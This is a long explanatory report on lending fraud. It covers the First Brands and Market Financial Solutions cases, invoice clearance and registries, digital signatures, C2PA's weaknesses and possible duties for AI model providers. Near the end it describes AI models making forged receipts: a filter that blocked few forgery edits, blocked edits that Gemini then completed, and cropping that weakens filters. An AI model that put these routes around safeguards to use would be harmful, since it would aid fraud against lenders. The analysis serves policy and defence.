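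The car-parts maker First Brands sold invoices to factors, companies that buy unpaid invoices at a discount and collect the full sum later. In some programmes, the customer approved each invoice before a finance company linked to that customer paid for it. In others, nobody asked the customer, and prosecutors say some of those invoices were false, as Trucks, Parts, Service's *Court filings detail alleged wrongdoing in First Brands’ collapse* (2026) explains. This is some evidence that confirming invoices with customers works, but it is weak, because anyone with a false invoice to sell would choose a programme without this check.

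### Matching the invoice to other records

An invoice for 500 brake pads should match an order for 500, a delivery record and, eventually, a payment. If the borrower supplies all of these, a forger can make them agree, so the lender needs at least one record from an outside source, such as the shipment's tracking page on the carrier's own website. That page may show only that a box reached an address. The box could have been empty, or the customer could have sent the goods back.

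The payment is the most useful record because it shows an amount and a payer. A customer who owes $8,976 won't pay $463,000. But this check comes late, often a month or two after the lender has advanced the money, and it works only if the lender can see who really paid.

### Controlling where customers pay

A lender can require that the borrower's customers pay into an account that only the lender can withdraw from. The borrower can get around this by paying in its own money under customers' names, as the distributor did, or by telling real customers to pay elsewhere. The lender can look for several "customers" that pay from the same bank account, and for large customers whose payments never arrive.

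Some lenders give up this protection and let the borrower collect the payments. Point Bonita, a fund run by an arm of the investment bank Jefferies, held about $715 million of invoices owed by First Brands' customers, such as Walmart and AutoZone. First Brands was responsible for directing the payments to the fund but stopped on 15 September 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Jefferies Fund Has $715 Million in First Brands’ Trade Debt* (2025). First Brands filed for bankruptcy two weeks later.

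Global Trade Review's *Weaknesses in US factoring programmes “critical” to First Brands alleged fraud* reports that one lawsuit accuses the fund's manager of putting "the proverbial wolf" in charge of the hen house. Jefferies replied in February that it "unequivocally did not engage in fraud". In a separate case, investors allege that Point Bonita claimed to control the collections when First Brands still did, according to Trucks, Parts, Service's *Judge approves Walbro sale, saving 600 jobs at former First Brands company*. The law firm Shumaker notes that First Brands disclosed receiving about $2.3 billion across all its factoring programmes that it had not passed on.

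Prosecutors also allege that Patrick James, the founder of First Brands, disguised loans as customer payments by sending money from undisclosed lenders through a separate collections company and then through First Brands' retail subsidiaries. A lender who saw only the last transfer would have taken it for income from sales.

### Visiting the borrower

In a field examination, the lender's staff or a hired firm visits the borrower, traces a sample of invoices through its records, counts stock and recalculates the borrowing base. The advisory firm RSM sells these examinations, and RSM Canada's *Fraud risk has become an increasingly important focus for private credit* (2026) lists duplicate pledging among the things they can detect. To detect it, the examiner has to learn that another lender exists.

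The borrower supplies most of what the examiner reads. Prosecutors allege that First Brands staff kept "bridge" files comparing the true accounts with the manipulated ones. An examiner who received only the manipulated set could find no inconsistencies. When a lender asked about hidden debts in July 2025, a senior executive replied that the company had no off-balance-sheet financing involving special-purpose entities. Prosecutors put its off-balance-sheet debt at $2 billion.

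Stock counts have a similar weakness. If two lenders each send someone to the same warehouse in different weeks, both will find the brake pads on the shelves. A surprise visit makes it harder for a company to borrow stock for the day, but it doesn't show who else has a claim on the stock.

One expert told Alternative Credit Investor that nearly every credit agreement gives lenders audit rights, but they rarely use them because competition to lend has lowered standards.

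### First Brands

If a borrower pledges the same $10 million of invoices to two lenders, and each advances 80 percent, it raises $16 million. If the borrower then fails, its customers owe only $10 million. A lender with a clear first claim recovers its $8 million, and the other recovers the remaining $2 million. Every invoice is genuine and accurate, so neither a forgery detector nor a call to the customer would reveal the double pledge.

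In January 2026 prosecutors charged Patrick James of First Brands and his brother Edward, a former senior executive there, with fraud. They allege that from 2018 onwards employees submitted invented, inflated and double-pledged invoices (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *First Brands Executives Charged With Multibillion-Dollar Fraud*, 2026). Some customers' invoices were real, but prosecutors say the factors held $2.7 billion of fake receivables by the time of the bankruptcy.

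In June 2025, First Brands billed a customer $8,976.24 for a genuine sale of parts. It allegedly sold the invoice to one factor as a debt of $17,826.26 and, three days later, to another as a debt of $463,734.92. Together, the two factors believed they had bought about 54 times what the customer owed.

First Brands allegedly gave the factors false information about its invoices, which a genuine invoice could expose. In about 2023, a factor asked to see some of the invoices it had bought, and a junior employee sent the real ones. The factor's audit partner found "huge" differences between them and the earlier figures. Patrick James then allegedly restricted emails from that factor to a single executive. The factor could also have called the customers, but there is no sign that it did.

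The inventory allegations are closer to pure double pledging. Companies that James controlled borrowed from at least three lenders to buy inventory from First Brands, and pledged that inventory as security. Prosecutors say it was already pledged to First Brands' main lenders and stayed on First Brands' balance sheet. Onset, one of the financiers, says it received falsified inventory schedules and that much of its collateral, if it existed, was pledged to two or three lenders. First Brands is suing Onset, alleging that it secretly worked with Edward James. Onset has asked the court to dismiss the claim.

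#### The evidence and the denials

The strongest evidence so far comes from former executives. Peter Brumbergs, a former vice president, pleaded guilty and told a judge that he had inflated invoices and double-pledged collateral, according to Bloomberg Law's *First Brands Executive Brumbergs Detailed Fraud in Guilty Plea* (2026). Stephen Graham, the former finance chief, has also pleaded guilty and will testify against the brothers. Both are cooperating with prosecutors while they await sentencing, so they have an incentive to help the prosecution.

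Charles Moore, who took over as chief executive of First Brands, testified in July 2026 that several finance employees had acknowledged altering invoices. Wells (2026) reports in *NEW FIRST BRANDS CEO DETAILS ALLEGED FRAUD IN BANKRUPTCY COURT* that Moore also cited internal messages from 2022 about creating "dummy invoices". The alleged scheme began years before ChatGPT, so it did not depend on generative AI.

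A court-appointed examiner, Martin De Luca, concluded that fabricated, duplicated or overstated receivables often backed First Brands' factoring, according to 9fin's *Colorable fraud, substantive consolidation claims emerge in First Brands*. He also identified $720 million in transfers to entities connected with Patrick James.

Both brothers have pleaded not guilty. Patrick James's lawyers call the examiner's report unfair and object to how closely the examiner worked with prosecutors. They also argue that the company's account leaves out hundreds of millions of dollars that Patrick put back into the business. Edward James's lawyer, Seth DuCharme, told CBS News on the day of the charges that the government had not produced "a shred of evidence" against his client. The brothers' trial, once set for July 2026, should now start in February 2027, according to Trucks, Parts, Service's *Former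 First Brands execs released from home confinement* (2026).

The lenders may wait a long time for their money. The company's advisers expected lawsuits against insiders and business partners to recover about $2 billion by the end of 2028. Claims Journal's *First Brands Bankruptcy-Payout Plan Rejected by Federal Judge* (2026) reports that in August the bankruptcy judge rejected a payout plan that relied on those lawsuits, calling it unrealistic. On 1 September he converted the case to a liquidation under a trustee.

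### Market Financial Solutions

Market Financial Solutions (MFS), a British company, borrowed from banks and funds to make short-term loans secured on property. It went into administration, a British insolvency procedure, in late February 2026, after allegations that it had pledged the same property as security for several loans. Barclays, HSBC, Santander and Jefferies are among the exposed lenders, and Alternative Credit Investor puts the combined potential losses in the hundreds of millions.

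A funder might not notice that a mortgage has been pledged twice. In a hypothetical case, MFS lends £1 million on a house and offers the mortgage as collateral to two banks. Each bank can check the valuation, the borrower's identity and the Land Registry entry, and all of them will be genuine. The Land Registry records who holds the mortgage, but usually not whether the holder has pledged it to someone else. The register of company charges shows what a company has pledged, though an entry may cover a whole pool of loans without naming each house. The banks would find the overlap by comparing their lists, or by insisting that an independent custodian hold the mortgage papers and release them to only one funder.

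The full facts may take years to establish. *Skuggbankens kollaps blev guldgruva för jurister* (Colliander, 2026) reports that by October the dispute between creditors and MFS's founder, Paresh Raja, had produced at least 20 active court cases, and that Raja is accused of receiving more than £400 million. *Natwest banked company used by MFS founder to ‘siphon off’ cash* (Norman, 2026) reports that NatWest provided banking to a company that Raja allegedly used to take money out. These remain allegations, and Raja is contesting the creditors' claims in court. The Financial Reporting Council, the British audit regulator, is also investigating accountancy firms linked to MFS, according to *MFS collapse triggers probe into failed UK lender's auditors* (Griffin, 2026).

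### Invoices that the tax office has cleared

Some countries require clearance, in which the seller's software sends each invoice to the tax authority, or to a firm the authority has approved, before the invoice becomes valid. The system checks the format, the tax numbers and usually whether the same invoice already exists, then returns a unique number or digital seal. Clearance is meant to help collect value added tax (VAT), but a lender who can look up the number can also see what the seller originally declared, in a record the seller doesn't control.

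| Country | Who must clear invoices to other businesses, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mexico, Chile | Practically all businesses |
| Brazil | Sellers of goods |
| Italy | Nearly all businesses, since 2019 |
| India | Businesses with annual turnover above 50 million rupees |
| Saudi Arabia | VAT-registered businesses, brought in by size since 2023 |
| Romania | Nearly all businesses, since 2024 |
| Poland | Most businesses, since February or April 2026; the smallest follow in 2027 |

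Several other countries, including Peru, Colombia and Malaysia, have similar systems. Belgium has required structured electronic invoices between businesses since January 2026, and France has required larger companies to issue them since September, but neither country's tax authority approves each invoice first. The United States has no national requirement for electronic invoicing, and Britain does not plan to introduce one until 2029.

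Clearance would have exposed the alleged inflation at First Brands, since both factors could have looked up the invoice and found $8,976.24. But it would not have stopped the company from selling the invoice twice at the correct price.

An invented invoice can also pass, because the system cannot check whether goods moved. But the seller owes tax on it, as on invented income. At a VAT rate of 20 percent, the distributor's $3 million of invented invoices would create a $600,000 tax bill, a quarter of the $2.4 million it borrowed against them. The distributor could later try to cancel the bill with a credit note or false purchase invoices, so a lender should look up the invoice again just before paying out and from time to time afterwards.

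#### Evidence from Peru and Mexico

The best evidence on electronic invoicing comes from tax research. Bellon, Dabla-Norris and colleagues (2022) compared firms in Peru that had to adopt electronic invoices earlier with firms that had to adopt them later. Reported sales, purchases and value added rose by more than 5 percent in the first year, mostly among smaller firms and in sectors with more evasion, which is good evidence that firms hid less. But a company that invents invoices to borrow against them overstates its sales, so a system that catches hidden sales may not catch this fraud. Nobody seems to have published a comparable measurement for fraud against lenders.

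Many sham invoices can get through clearance, as Mexico's experience shows. Its tax authority publishes a list of companies that it believes sold invoices for transactions that never took place, mainly so that buyers could claim false tax deductions. By mid-2019 it had identified about 8,200 such companies and linked them to nearly 9 million invoices. Mexican businesses had needed clearance for every invoice since 2014, so most of these invoices presumably carried a valid seal. But the clearance records helped the authority trace them afterwards, and a lender in Mexico can check a borrower and its customers against the list.

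### Registries that stop double financing

A registry helps lenders check whether someone has already financed an invoice, which clearance does not show. Before paying, a lender submits the invoice's details, often as a short code computed from them, called a fingerprint. If another lender has already submitted the same fingerprint, the registry returns a warning. Competing lenders can use the registry without showing one another their customers' names.

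Whether a registry detects a duplicate invoice depends on which details the fingerprint includes. If it included the amount, First Brands' $8,976.24 invoice would have produced one code at $17,826.26 and a different one at $463,734.92, and the registry would have found no match. A fingerprint based on the seller's tax number and the invoice number would have matched. But a borrower could get around this by giving the same sale two invoice numbers, which is much easier where no tax authority issues or checks them.

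Chile combines the two systems. The tax authority that clears an electronic invoice also keeps a public register of its transfers, so a finance company can see whether the seller has already sold the invoice. The customer has eight days to reject an invoice. If it doesn't, it generally can't use a dispute over the goods to avoid paying the finance company, so it has a reason to check the invoice.

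In India, the official platforms for selling invoices require the customer to accept each one before financiers bid, and the platforms check new invoices against one another's records. In Singapore, a group of banks began testing a shared registry in 2020, after the collapse of several commodity traders. These systems should make it harder to finance the same invoice twice, but published before-and-after figures on fraud are lacking. A count of blocked duplicates wouldn't show how much fraud was prevented, because some of them would be honest resubmissions.

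American lenders already have a public filing system, but it is organized by borrower. A lender can file a notice claiming, say, all of a company's receivables without listing any invoice. The asset manager Rithm Capital points out in *What First Brands and Tricolor Reveal About ABF Oversight* that, without an invoice-level registry or an independent check, two lenders relying on the borrower's own schedules can each believe they have the first claim. Rithm invests in this kind of lending and would benefit from better records.

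A registry also protects a lender only against claims by other lenders who use it. First Brands raised money from banks, factors, private funds and inventory financiers, in some cases through nominally separate companies. An invoice registry open only to banks would have left out many of those deals and all of the inventory.

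## Digital signatures and provenance standards

Bank feeds and invoice registries require the lender to contact someone other than the applicant. A digital signature removes that need for a document, because the issuer attaches a code that only it could have produced. The applicant can give the lender the file, and the lender checks the code on its own computer. Ren and colleagues point out that consistency checks can't prove who issued a document.

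A signature of this kind proves who issued a document, not whether AI made it. A missing AI label is weak evidence that a document is genuine, because labels and watermarks depend mostly on the companies that provide the models, and a forger can pick a tool that adds none. Honest applicants can supply statements with a bank's signature, which forgers can't make. If a bank used an AI model to lay out its statements and then signed them, they would be both AI-made and genuine.

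### How a signature exposes one changed digit

A bank that wants to sign its statements creates two mathematically related keys, which are very large numbers. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. With RSA, a widely used method, the steps are:

1. The bank's software computes a fingerprint of the finished file, a number that changes completely if anyone alters even one character.
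2. It combines the fingerprint with the private key. The result is the signature, which the software stores in the file.
3. The customer downloads the statement and sends it to the lender.
4. The lender's software computes the fingerprint of the file it received.
5. It applies the bank's public key to the signature, which recovers the fingerprint that the bank signed.
6. If the two fingerprints match, nobody has changed the file since the bank signed it.

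The forger in the earlier example changed one digit to raise a salary deposit from $2,100 to $4,100. The check fails because that edit changes the fingerprint. For example, if the fingerprint of a four-digit amount were its first digit, plus twice the second, three times the third and four times the fourth, the fingerprint of 2100 would be 4 and that of 4100 would be 6.

Suppose the bank's private key is 7, its public key is 3, and both sides divide by 33 and keep the remainder. To sign the genuine statement, whose fingerprint is 4, the bank raises 4 to the power of 7, which is 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. The lender raises 16 to the power of 3, which is 4,096, and divides by 33 to get a remainder of 4. This matches the fingerprint the lender computes from the genuine statement, but not the 6 it computes from the altered one.

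The forger needs a signature that produces 6, and anyone could find the answer, 30, by trying all 33 possibilities. Real keys have more than 600 digits, so trial and error is hopeless. The toy fingerprint is also weak, since 0200 and 2100 have the same one. With modern fingerprints, nobody knows a practical way to find two files that match. A better image model would not help a forger find a signature or a matching file.

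The forger can still sign the altered statement with a key of their own. A company called a certificate authority guards against this by checking the bank's identity and issuing a signed certificate that links the bank's name to its public key. Anyone can make a certificate with a bank's name on it, so the lender's software accepts only those issued by authorities on its trusted list.

A fingerprint without a key is much weaker. The Polish bank mBank's *Instrukcja weryfikacji kodów SHA256 dla klientów z systemem Windows 7* shows customers how to compare a PDF with a published fingerprint. This check works if the customer gets the fingerprint from the bank, but it can't help a lender who gets both the file and the fingerprint from the applicant, because a forger can compute the fingerprint of a forged file too.

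### Schemes in use

| Scheme | What the signature covers | Who signs | Use in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed or sealed PDF | The file | Bank, public body or other issuer | Some European banks and public bodies |
| Signed barcode (2D-Doc) | A few key facts | The issuer | French payslips, tax notices and proofs of address |
| C2PA Content Credentials | A file and a record of its history | Often the maker of the camera or software | Mostly images; no large bank is known to use it for statements |
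| Verifiable credential | Separate facts about a person or company | Any issuer | Little used in lending |
| EU digital identity wallet | Identity data and other official records | Member states and approved providers | A few countries |
| Mobile driving licence | The licence details and photo | The licensing authority | More than a dozen US states |
| Passport chip | Name, birth date, photo and other details | The issuing government | Most countries; border gates and some banking apps |

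#### Signed PDFs and electronic seals

EU law distinguishes signatures, which belong to individuals, from seals, which belong to organisations, according to the Technical University of Munich's guidance for staff. A bank would therefore seal a statement rather than sign it, although the mathematics is the same. The strongest type, the qualified seal, requires a certificate from a government-approved provider. Under the rule reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 35 Legal effects of electronic seals*, a court presumes that data under a qualified seal is intact and that its stated origin is correct, unless someone shows otherwise. The presumption does not cover whether the contents are true.

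At least one lender already uses digital seals in its loan process. ING's *Wytyczne dot. podpisów i pieczęci kwalifikowanych*, guidance from the Dutch group's Polish bank, allows certificates from the tax office and the social insurance institutions if they carry a qualified seal or signature. The person taking the application reviews the contents, and the bank checks the seal when it decides on the loan. Although the customer delivers the document, editing it would invalidate the seal.

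Some banks also sign their own statements. UBS's *Digital bank documents at a glance* says that the Swiss bank electronically signs all its digital documents, which include account statements, to prevent forgery. The Czech bank Fio signs the statements and payment confirmations that its customers download. Other offers are harder to interpret. Revolut's *How can I get a stamped and signed document?* describes a "signed and stamped" option for business statements, but a forger can draw a stamp that is only a picture on the page. The data company finAPI offers a signed PDF listing an account's transactions, according to its *Introduction to Signed Digital Bank Statement PDF*. If a data company signs such a file instead of the bank, the lender is relying on that company to have read the account correctly.

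Digitally signed statements seem to be rare in the United States and Britain, though nobody appears to have counted them. Fannie Mae's rules for downloaded statements accept an identifying banner. There is even less evidence on payroll firms. In 2019 ADP, one of the largest, was offering French employers delivery of payslips to a digital safe, along with electronic signing of personnel documents such as contracts. The safe protects the employee's copy from loss, but a lender who receives that copy from the employee still needs a signature or code from the employer to verify it.

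A lender may see a warning even when the bank has signed the document. Fio banka's *Ověření platnosti elektronicky podepsaných dokumentů* (2020) explains that Adobe's PDF reader marks a genuine statement as having "unknown validity" until the user tells the program to trust Fio's certificate. The user should first compare the certificate's fingerprint with the one in Fio's instructions. Ujjivan Small Finance Bank's *How to Validate Digital Signature in e-Aadhaar* describes the same warning on India's signed electronic identity document. A file that a forger signed with a home-made certificate would produce a similar warning, so a loan officer who routinely ignores it loses most of the benefit of the signature. Software that already holds the right certificates would avoid the problem, and a lender needs to set it up only once.

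#### Printouts, scans and screenshots

A digital signature is part of the file, so a printout or image of the file doesn't contain it. The University of Eastern Finland, which issues signed PDFs to its students, tells people who receive them not to accept a paper copy without the electronic document. In practice, readers often prefer paper. Credit Suisse's *Digital Signature*, written when the bank was still independent, noted that some tax offices accepted printouts of its signed documents while others insisted on the electronic original.

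France's 2D-Doc system puts a digital signature in a barcode printed on the page. According to a document from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, the code also holds the main facts, such as the name and net salary on a payslip or the reference income on a tax notice. Anyone can scan it from paper or a screen with a free phone app, which confirms who issued it and displays the signed facts for comparison with the page. A forger can change the printed salary but not the signed one in the code, and a code copied from another person's payslip will show that person's name.

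The signature protects only the data in the code. If the code holds the net salary but not the employee's start date, a forger can change the date and the scan will still look normal. A small barcode could easily hold a closing balance, but not two months of transactions.

#### C2PA Content Credentials

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. Its standard, Content Credentials, attaches a signed record of a file's history, including which tool created it, how it was edited and whether AI was involved. The standard can therefore be used both to label AI output and to show where a genuine file came from. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) lists PDFs and common Office files among the supported formats and reports that 54 products from 31 companies had passed the group's conformance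 tests by May.

The record contains a fingerprint of the file, and the signature relies on the same kind of certificate that PDF signatures have used since 2000 (C2PA, 2025). The edit history adds little to an ordinary PDF signature on a bank statement, which nobody should edit after the bank issues it. It could be more useful for photographs, such as those a borrower sends to show warehouse stock.

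A lender using these credentials has to check who signed them. C2PA's guidance calls a result "valid" if the signature is intact and "trusted" if the signer is also on the group's list. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) describes re-signing attacks, in which a forger replaces the record with one that makes different claims and can carry the forger's own valid signature.

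Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that C2PA should not yet be relied on for high-stakes uses such as financial disclosures. They altered the location stored with a Pixel phone's photo without invalidating its signature, because the standard lets a signer leave parts of a file unprotected. They also replaced the timestamp that is supposed to prove when someone signed the file. An image from a pilot by Arizona's secretary of state passed the C2PA check in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. US rules require lenders to keep some credit records for 25 months, which is longer than that image remained verifiable.

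C2PA says in its 2025 paper that a trusted timestamp keeps a record valid after the signing certificate expires, but this helps less if someone can replace the timestamp. Neal Krawetz, one of the critics, has developed a rival system, but the demonstrations are specific enough for others to repeat. C2PA adopted some of the suggested fixes in version 2.3 in January 2026 and none in version 2.4 in April. The faults are in C2PA's rules and the tools built on them, not in the underlying mathematics, so they don't necessarily affect PDF signatures.

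#### Verifiable credentials and identity wallets

Removing a page from a signed PDF or blacking out a line breaks the signature, so the holder must share the whole document to keep the signature valid. A verifiable credential lets the holder show some facts and hide others. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, publishes the general data model for these credentials.

In one common design, the issuer combines each fact, such as a salary or an address, with its own random number, computes a fingerprint of the pair and signs the list of fingerprints. To prove a salary, the applicant gives the lender the signed list, the salary and its random number. The lender recomputes that fingerprint and looks for it in the list. The address stays hidden, and its random number prevents the lender from guessing it by computing the fingerprints of likely addresses. A bank could use this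 design to certify an applicant's average monthly income without revealing two years of spending.

The credential usually also contains a public key, and the matching private key stays on the applicant's phone. The lender sends a new random number for the phone to sign. This stops someone who has only copied the credential from using it, but not someone who borrows the phone and its passcode.

The EU's digital identity wallet will put this in a phone app for residents and businesses. The *eIDAS Regulation* (2024) created the framework, and member states have until 24 December 2026 to offer a wallet, but most will miss the date. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) counted three countries that had launched one by mid-September. In Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026), Latvian official Gatis Ozols said that practically no country would be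 on time and that the European Commission was still working on certification requirements.

About a year after that deadline, the regulation should require banks to accept the wallet from customers who choose to use it. Official descriptions emphasise identity cards, driving licences and education records, so the wallet will help with KYC well before it helps verify income. A lender could use it to confirm that an applicant exists and is who they claim to be, but would still have to find out what they earn.

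#### Mobile driving licences and passport chips

A mobile driving licence works in much the same way. The licensing authority signs a digital fingerprint of each detail, and the phone proves that the licence is not a copy. More than a dozen US states issue these licences, and airport security accepts many of them. A screenshot gives a lender no protection, because it contains only the picture and not the data that the phone and the reading device exchange as proof.

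Passports have offered a similar check for about twenty years. The issuing government digitally signs the chip's contents, including the holder's photo, and an ordinary phone held against the passport can read the chip. An image model can't produce a signed chip, so an OnlyFake picture would fail at a firm that insists on reading one. A forger could copy a genuine chip's data onto a blank chip, and the signature would still pass. Many passports therefore also contain a secret key that can't be read out, which lets the phone detect the copy.

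The firm must still compare the applicant's face with the signed photo, in case the passport is stolen or borrowed. Many people have no passport, and many driving licences have no chip, so for those applicants firms still have to examine a photograph of a card.

### When most documents are unsigned

If few issuers sign their documents, a lender can't infer much from a missing signature. A forger can delete a document's signature or submit a fake statement from a bank that never signs.

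The earlier invented example, with 950 honest applicants and 45 dishonest ones with passable forgeries, shows how slowly this changes, assuming none of the forgers can produce a signed statement.

| Honest applicants with a signed statement | Honest applicants without one | Forgers without one | Forged share of unsigned statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 950 | 45 | 4.5% |
| 10% | 855 | 45 | 5.0% |
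| 50% | 475 | 45 | 8.7% |
| 90% | 95 | 45 | 32% |
| 98% | 19 | 45 | 70% |

Even when half of the honest applicants have signed statements, more than nine in ten unsigned statements are genuine. A lender that refused every applicant without a signed statement would turn away 475 honest people to stop 45 forgers. Signatures are still useful from the start, because a lender can quickly approve applicants who have them and use its time to check the others, for example by asking their banks to confirm the balance.

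A lender that knows which banks sign their statements can do better than the table suggests. If a bank signs every statement, an unsigned one from that bank is suspicious even if other banks don't sign theirs. The lender can then ask for the original file, which an honest customer can download again in a minute. Forgers would then switch to faking statements from banks that don't sign, but the lender would know to check those statements more closely.

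### Stolen keys and careless checks

Anyone who steals a bank's private key can sign false statements that will pass verification until the bank notices and revokes its certificate. A corrupt employee with access to the signing system might be able to do the same without stealing the key. A careless certificate authority can cause the same damage by issuing a certificate in the bank's name to someone else. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued hundreds of false certificates for websites, including Google's. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt within weeks.

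Revoking a signing certificate helps a lender only if the lender's software checks for revocation. In September 2025 the photographer Adam Horshack got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated picture. Nikon revoked the certificates it had issued, but PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that the available checking tools did not look for revoked certificates by default. More than six months after the revocation, Golaszewski and colleagues found that one Adobe tool still reported the signature as valid, while another tool reported it as invalid without mentioning the revocation. Before relying on a product, a lender can test it with a file signed with a revoked certificate.

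Researchers have also found ways to alter signed PDFs so that common viewers still showed the signature as valid, though software makers have fixed many of these flaws. Quantum computers might one day threaten signatures too, by working out a private key from the public one. In early 2026, the PDF Association's *Cryptography and Provenance TWG*, an industry working group, was discussing signatures that would resist this.

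### Genuine signatures on false documents

A digital signature does not prevent fraud by the signer. The wholesaler in the earlier example could have used a valid certificate to sign its invoice for goods nobody ordered, and First Brands could have signed a separate version of the same invoice for each factor. According to C2PA's paper, Content Credentials do not indicate whether the recorded facts are true.

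Signatures are therefore most useful when the issuer has no stake in the deal. If audit firms had signed every report and investors had refused unsigned ones, the two fake audit reports that prosecutors describe in the GameOn case would have failed immediately, unless the forger had an audit firm's key. A signed bank statement would have shown the balance of $25.93. But signatures, like direct feeds, do nothing about false payroll entries or staged deposits.

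A customer's signature on an invoice protects a lender better than the seller's does. If the customer signs to confirm that the goods arrived and the sum is due, the seller can't invent the debt without the customer's key or cooperation. The lender still has to verify that the key belongs to the real customer and check separately for double financing.

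## What model providers could be required to do

A digital signature lets an honest issuer prove that a document is genuine. Several governments have instead started with rules for model providers, the companies that develop generative models or offer access to them. The law could impose any of five duties on providers, but it now covers them very unevenly.

| Duty | What some providers already do | The law in December 2026 |
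|---|---|---|
| Refuse forgery requests | OpenAI and Ideogram filter requests | Not part of the EU or California marking laws |
| Mark outputs | OpenAI puts metadata and a watermark in its images | The EU, California and China require marks |
| Tell a lender whether its model made a file | OpenAI has a public checking tool | California requires a free tool |
| Verify users and keep logs | OpenAI has asked some developers for identification | China requires identity checks, and California restricts them |
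| Pay for losses | No provider is known to do so | Governments can fine providers that don't mark, but lenders get none of the money |

### Forgeries that never reach a provider

None of these duties affects a forger who doesn't use a provider's model. Inscribe found template forgery two to three times as common as AI-generated forgery in the first half of 2026. Even a provider rule that stopped all AI-generated forgery would therefore have removed only a quarter to a third of the two kinds combined, and some of the forgers it stopped would have bought a template instead.

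Forgers can also download an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the files needed to run it, and run it on their own computer, where no provider sees the request. How much this matters depends on how well such models forge documents. When Wu and colleagues chose tools for AIForge-Doc, only two hosted services, Google's Gemini and Ideogram, met their standard, and the two open Stable Diffusion models they tried were unusable. One blurred the text, and the other sometimes drew the words of the instruction onto the receipt. The researchers tried 20 wordings on each of four rejected tools, two of them open, and none of the 320 results was good enough to keep.

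That supports a common defense of provider duties, that the good tools come from a few companies, so a rule for those companies reaches most people who forge by typing a request. But the test is from February 2026 or earlier, and the researchers couldn't run a third open model because it needed too much graphics memory. By September, Fu and colleagues were testing detectors on documents edited with Qwen-Image-Edit, which Alibaba publishes for anyone to download. They did not measure how many of those edits would fool a lender. The hosted services' advantage probably shrinks with each new open model.

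Duties on model providers look most promising against casual forgers. Someone who wants to add $500 a month to a payslip may well ask the chatbot they already use, but is less likely to install an open model or look for an underground template seller. If the chatbot refuses, some will give up. Others will try a second chatbot, so the effect of these duties depends on whether providers all refuse the same things.

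### Refusing the request

OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes three points at which the company's image tools can stop a request. The chat model can refuse it, a separate monitoring model checks the text and pictures sent to the image generator, and the monitor checks the finished picture before the user sees it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all forbid customers to use their models for fraud.

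Model providers can seldom tell from a request what the user intends. In American Banker's *'This is an arms race'*, the consultant Sepideh Rowland describes asking Microsoft Copilot for a $217 dinner receipt for three people at a named Washington restaurant. Copilot used real dishes and prices from the restaurant's menu, and added crumpled paper and a small water stain when Rowland asked for them. An employee padding an expense claim might type the same words, but so might someone making a film prop. When fake receipts made with GPT-4o spread in 2025, OpenAI told TechCrunch that the receipts could have honest uses, such as teaching people about money.

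Imitation financial documents have many honest uses. A designer may need a mock-up of a bank statement, a programmer may need invented payslips to test software, and an employee who has lost a payslip may want to recreate it. A lender that follows the earlier advice to test a detector on forgeries it has made itself needs a tool that will make them.

#### The filter that stopped 83 requests

AIForge-Doc provides a small, accidental test of a safety filter. Wu and colleagues assigned about 500 edits to Ideogram, whose filter blocked 83 of them, or 16.6 percent. Most of these were receipts with the real addresses and registration numbers of Malaysian businesses, or forms with government content. The researchers then sent the 81 distinct edits among those blocked to Gemini, which completed them all.

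All 500 edits were forgeries, and the instructions required each change to be visually indistinguishable from the original. The filter let about five in six through. The ones it stopped seem to have contained ordinary business details that would also appear in honest requests to tidy up a receipt. The filter may not have been designed to detect forgery, and both services have probably changed since. The result still suggests that a provider can have a filter, and report that it works, without stopping many forgeries.

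The researchers' method also made filtering harder. They sent only a small crop of the document around the field they wanted to change, so that the model would not alter the rest of the page. Three lines of a receipt give a filter little evidence of what the document is. A forger could crop a bank statement the same way.

#### What a stricter filter would cost

Suppose a provider receives 1 million requests involving financial documents, 1,000 of them from forgers, and its filter catches 90 percent of the forgers but wrongly stops 4 percent of everyone else. The filter would block 900 forgeries and 39,960 honest requests. A lender that suspects an applicant can ask for another document, but a provider can't easily check what a user plans to do with an image.

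Model providers could improve their odds of stopping forgery in two ways. The first is to treat types of document differently. The FBI warned in December 2024 that generative AI makes counterfeit identity documents much easier to produce. Few honest people need a realistic passport in an invented name, so a provider can refuse nearly all such requests with little effect on legitimate users. The second is to look at an account's behaviour over time. One altered payslip may have an innocent explanation, but 100 payslips for 100 different people, all from the same employer and all made in one evening, are hard to explain innocently. No single lender would see that pattern if the forger spread the payslips over several lenders.

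### The marking laws

Lawmakers have mostly required marks on AI-generated content. The provider marks everything, so it doesn't have to guess a user's purpose. The mark can be metadata, such as a signed C2PA record, or a watermark, which is a pattern spread through the content itself. A watermark in an image, for example, can consist of tiny pixel changes that software can detect but people can't see.

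#### The European Union

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can recognise them as AI-made. The rule has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that reached the EU market on or after that date. A late amendment gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply (Lewis Silkin, 2026). Providers that don't comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

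Ropes & Gray, another law firm, notes that providers do not have to label content made before 2 August. The article also exempts tools that only help with standard editing or don't substantially change the meaning of what the user supplied. Raising a salary from $2,100 to $4,100 changes the meaning, so the exemption shouldn't cover it.

A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply with the law. Its signatories add signed, time-stamped metadata and an imperceptible watermark to their models' outputs. According to the law firm PLMJ, logging and fingerprinting outputs are optional and don't satisfy the law on their own. The European Commission (2026) listed 103 signatories to the section for providers on 18 November, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Black Forest Labs, which develops the FLUX image models. Ideogram and Midjourney were not on the list, but the law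 applies to anyone offering such a system in the EU, whether or not they sign.

#### California

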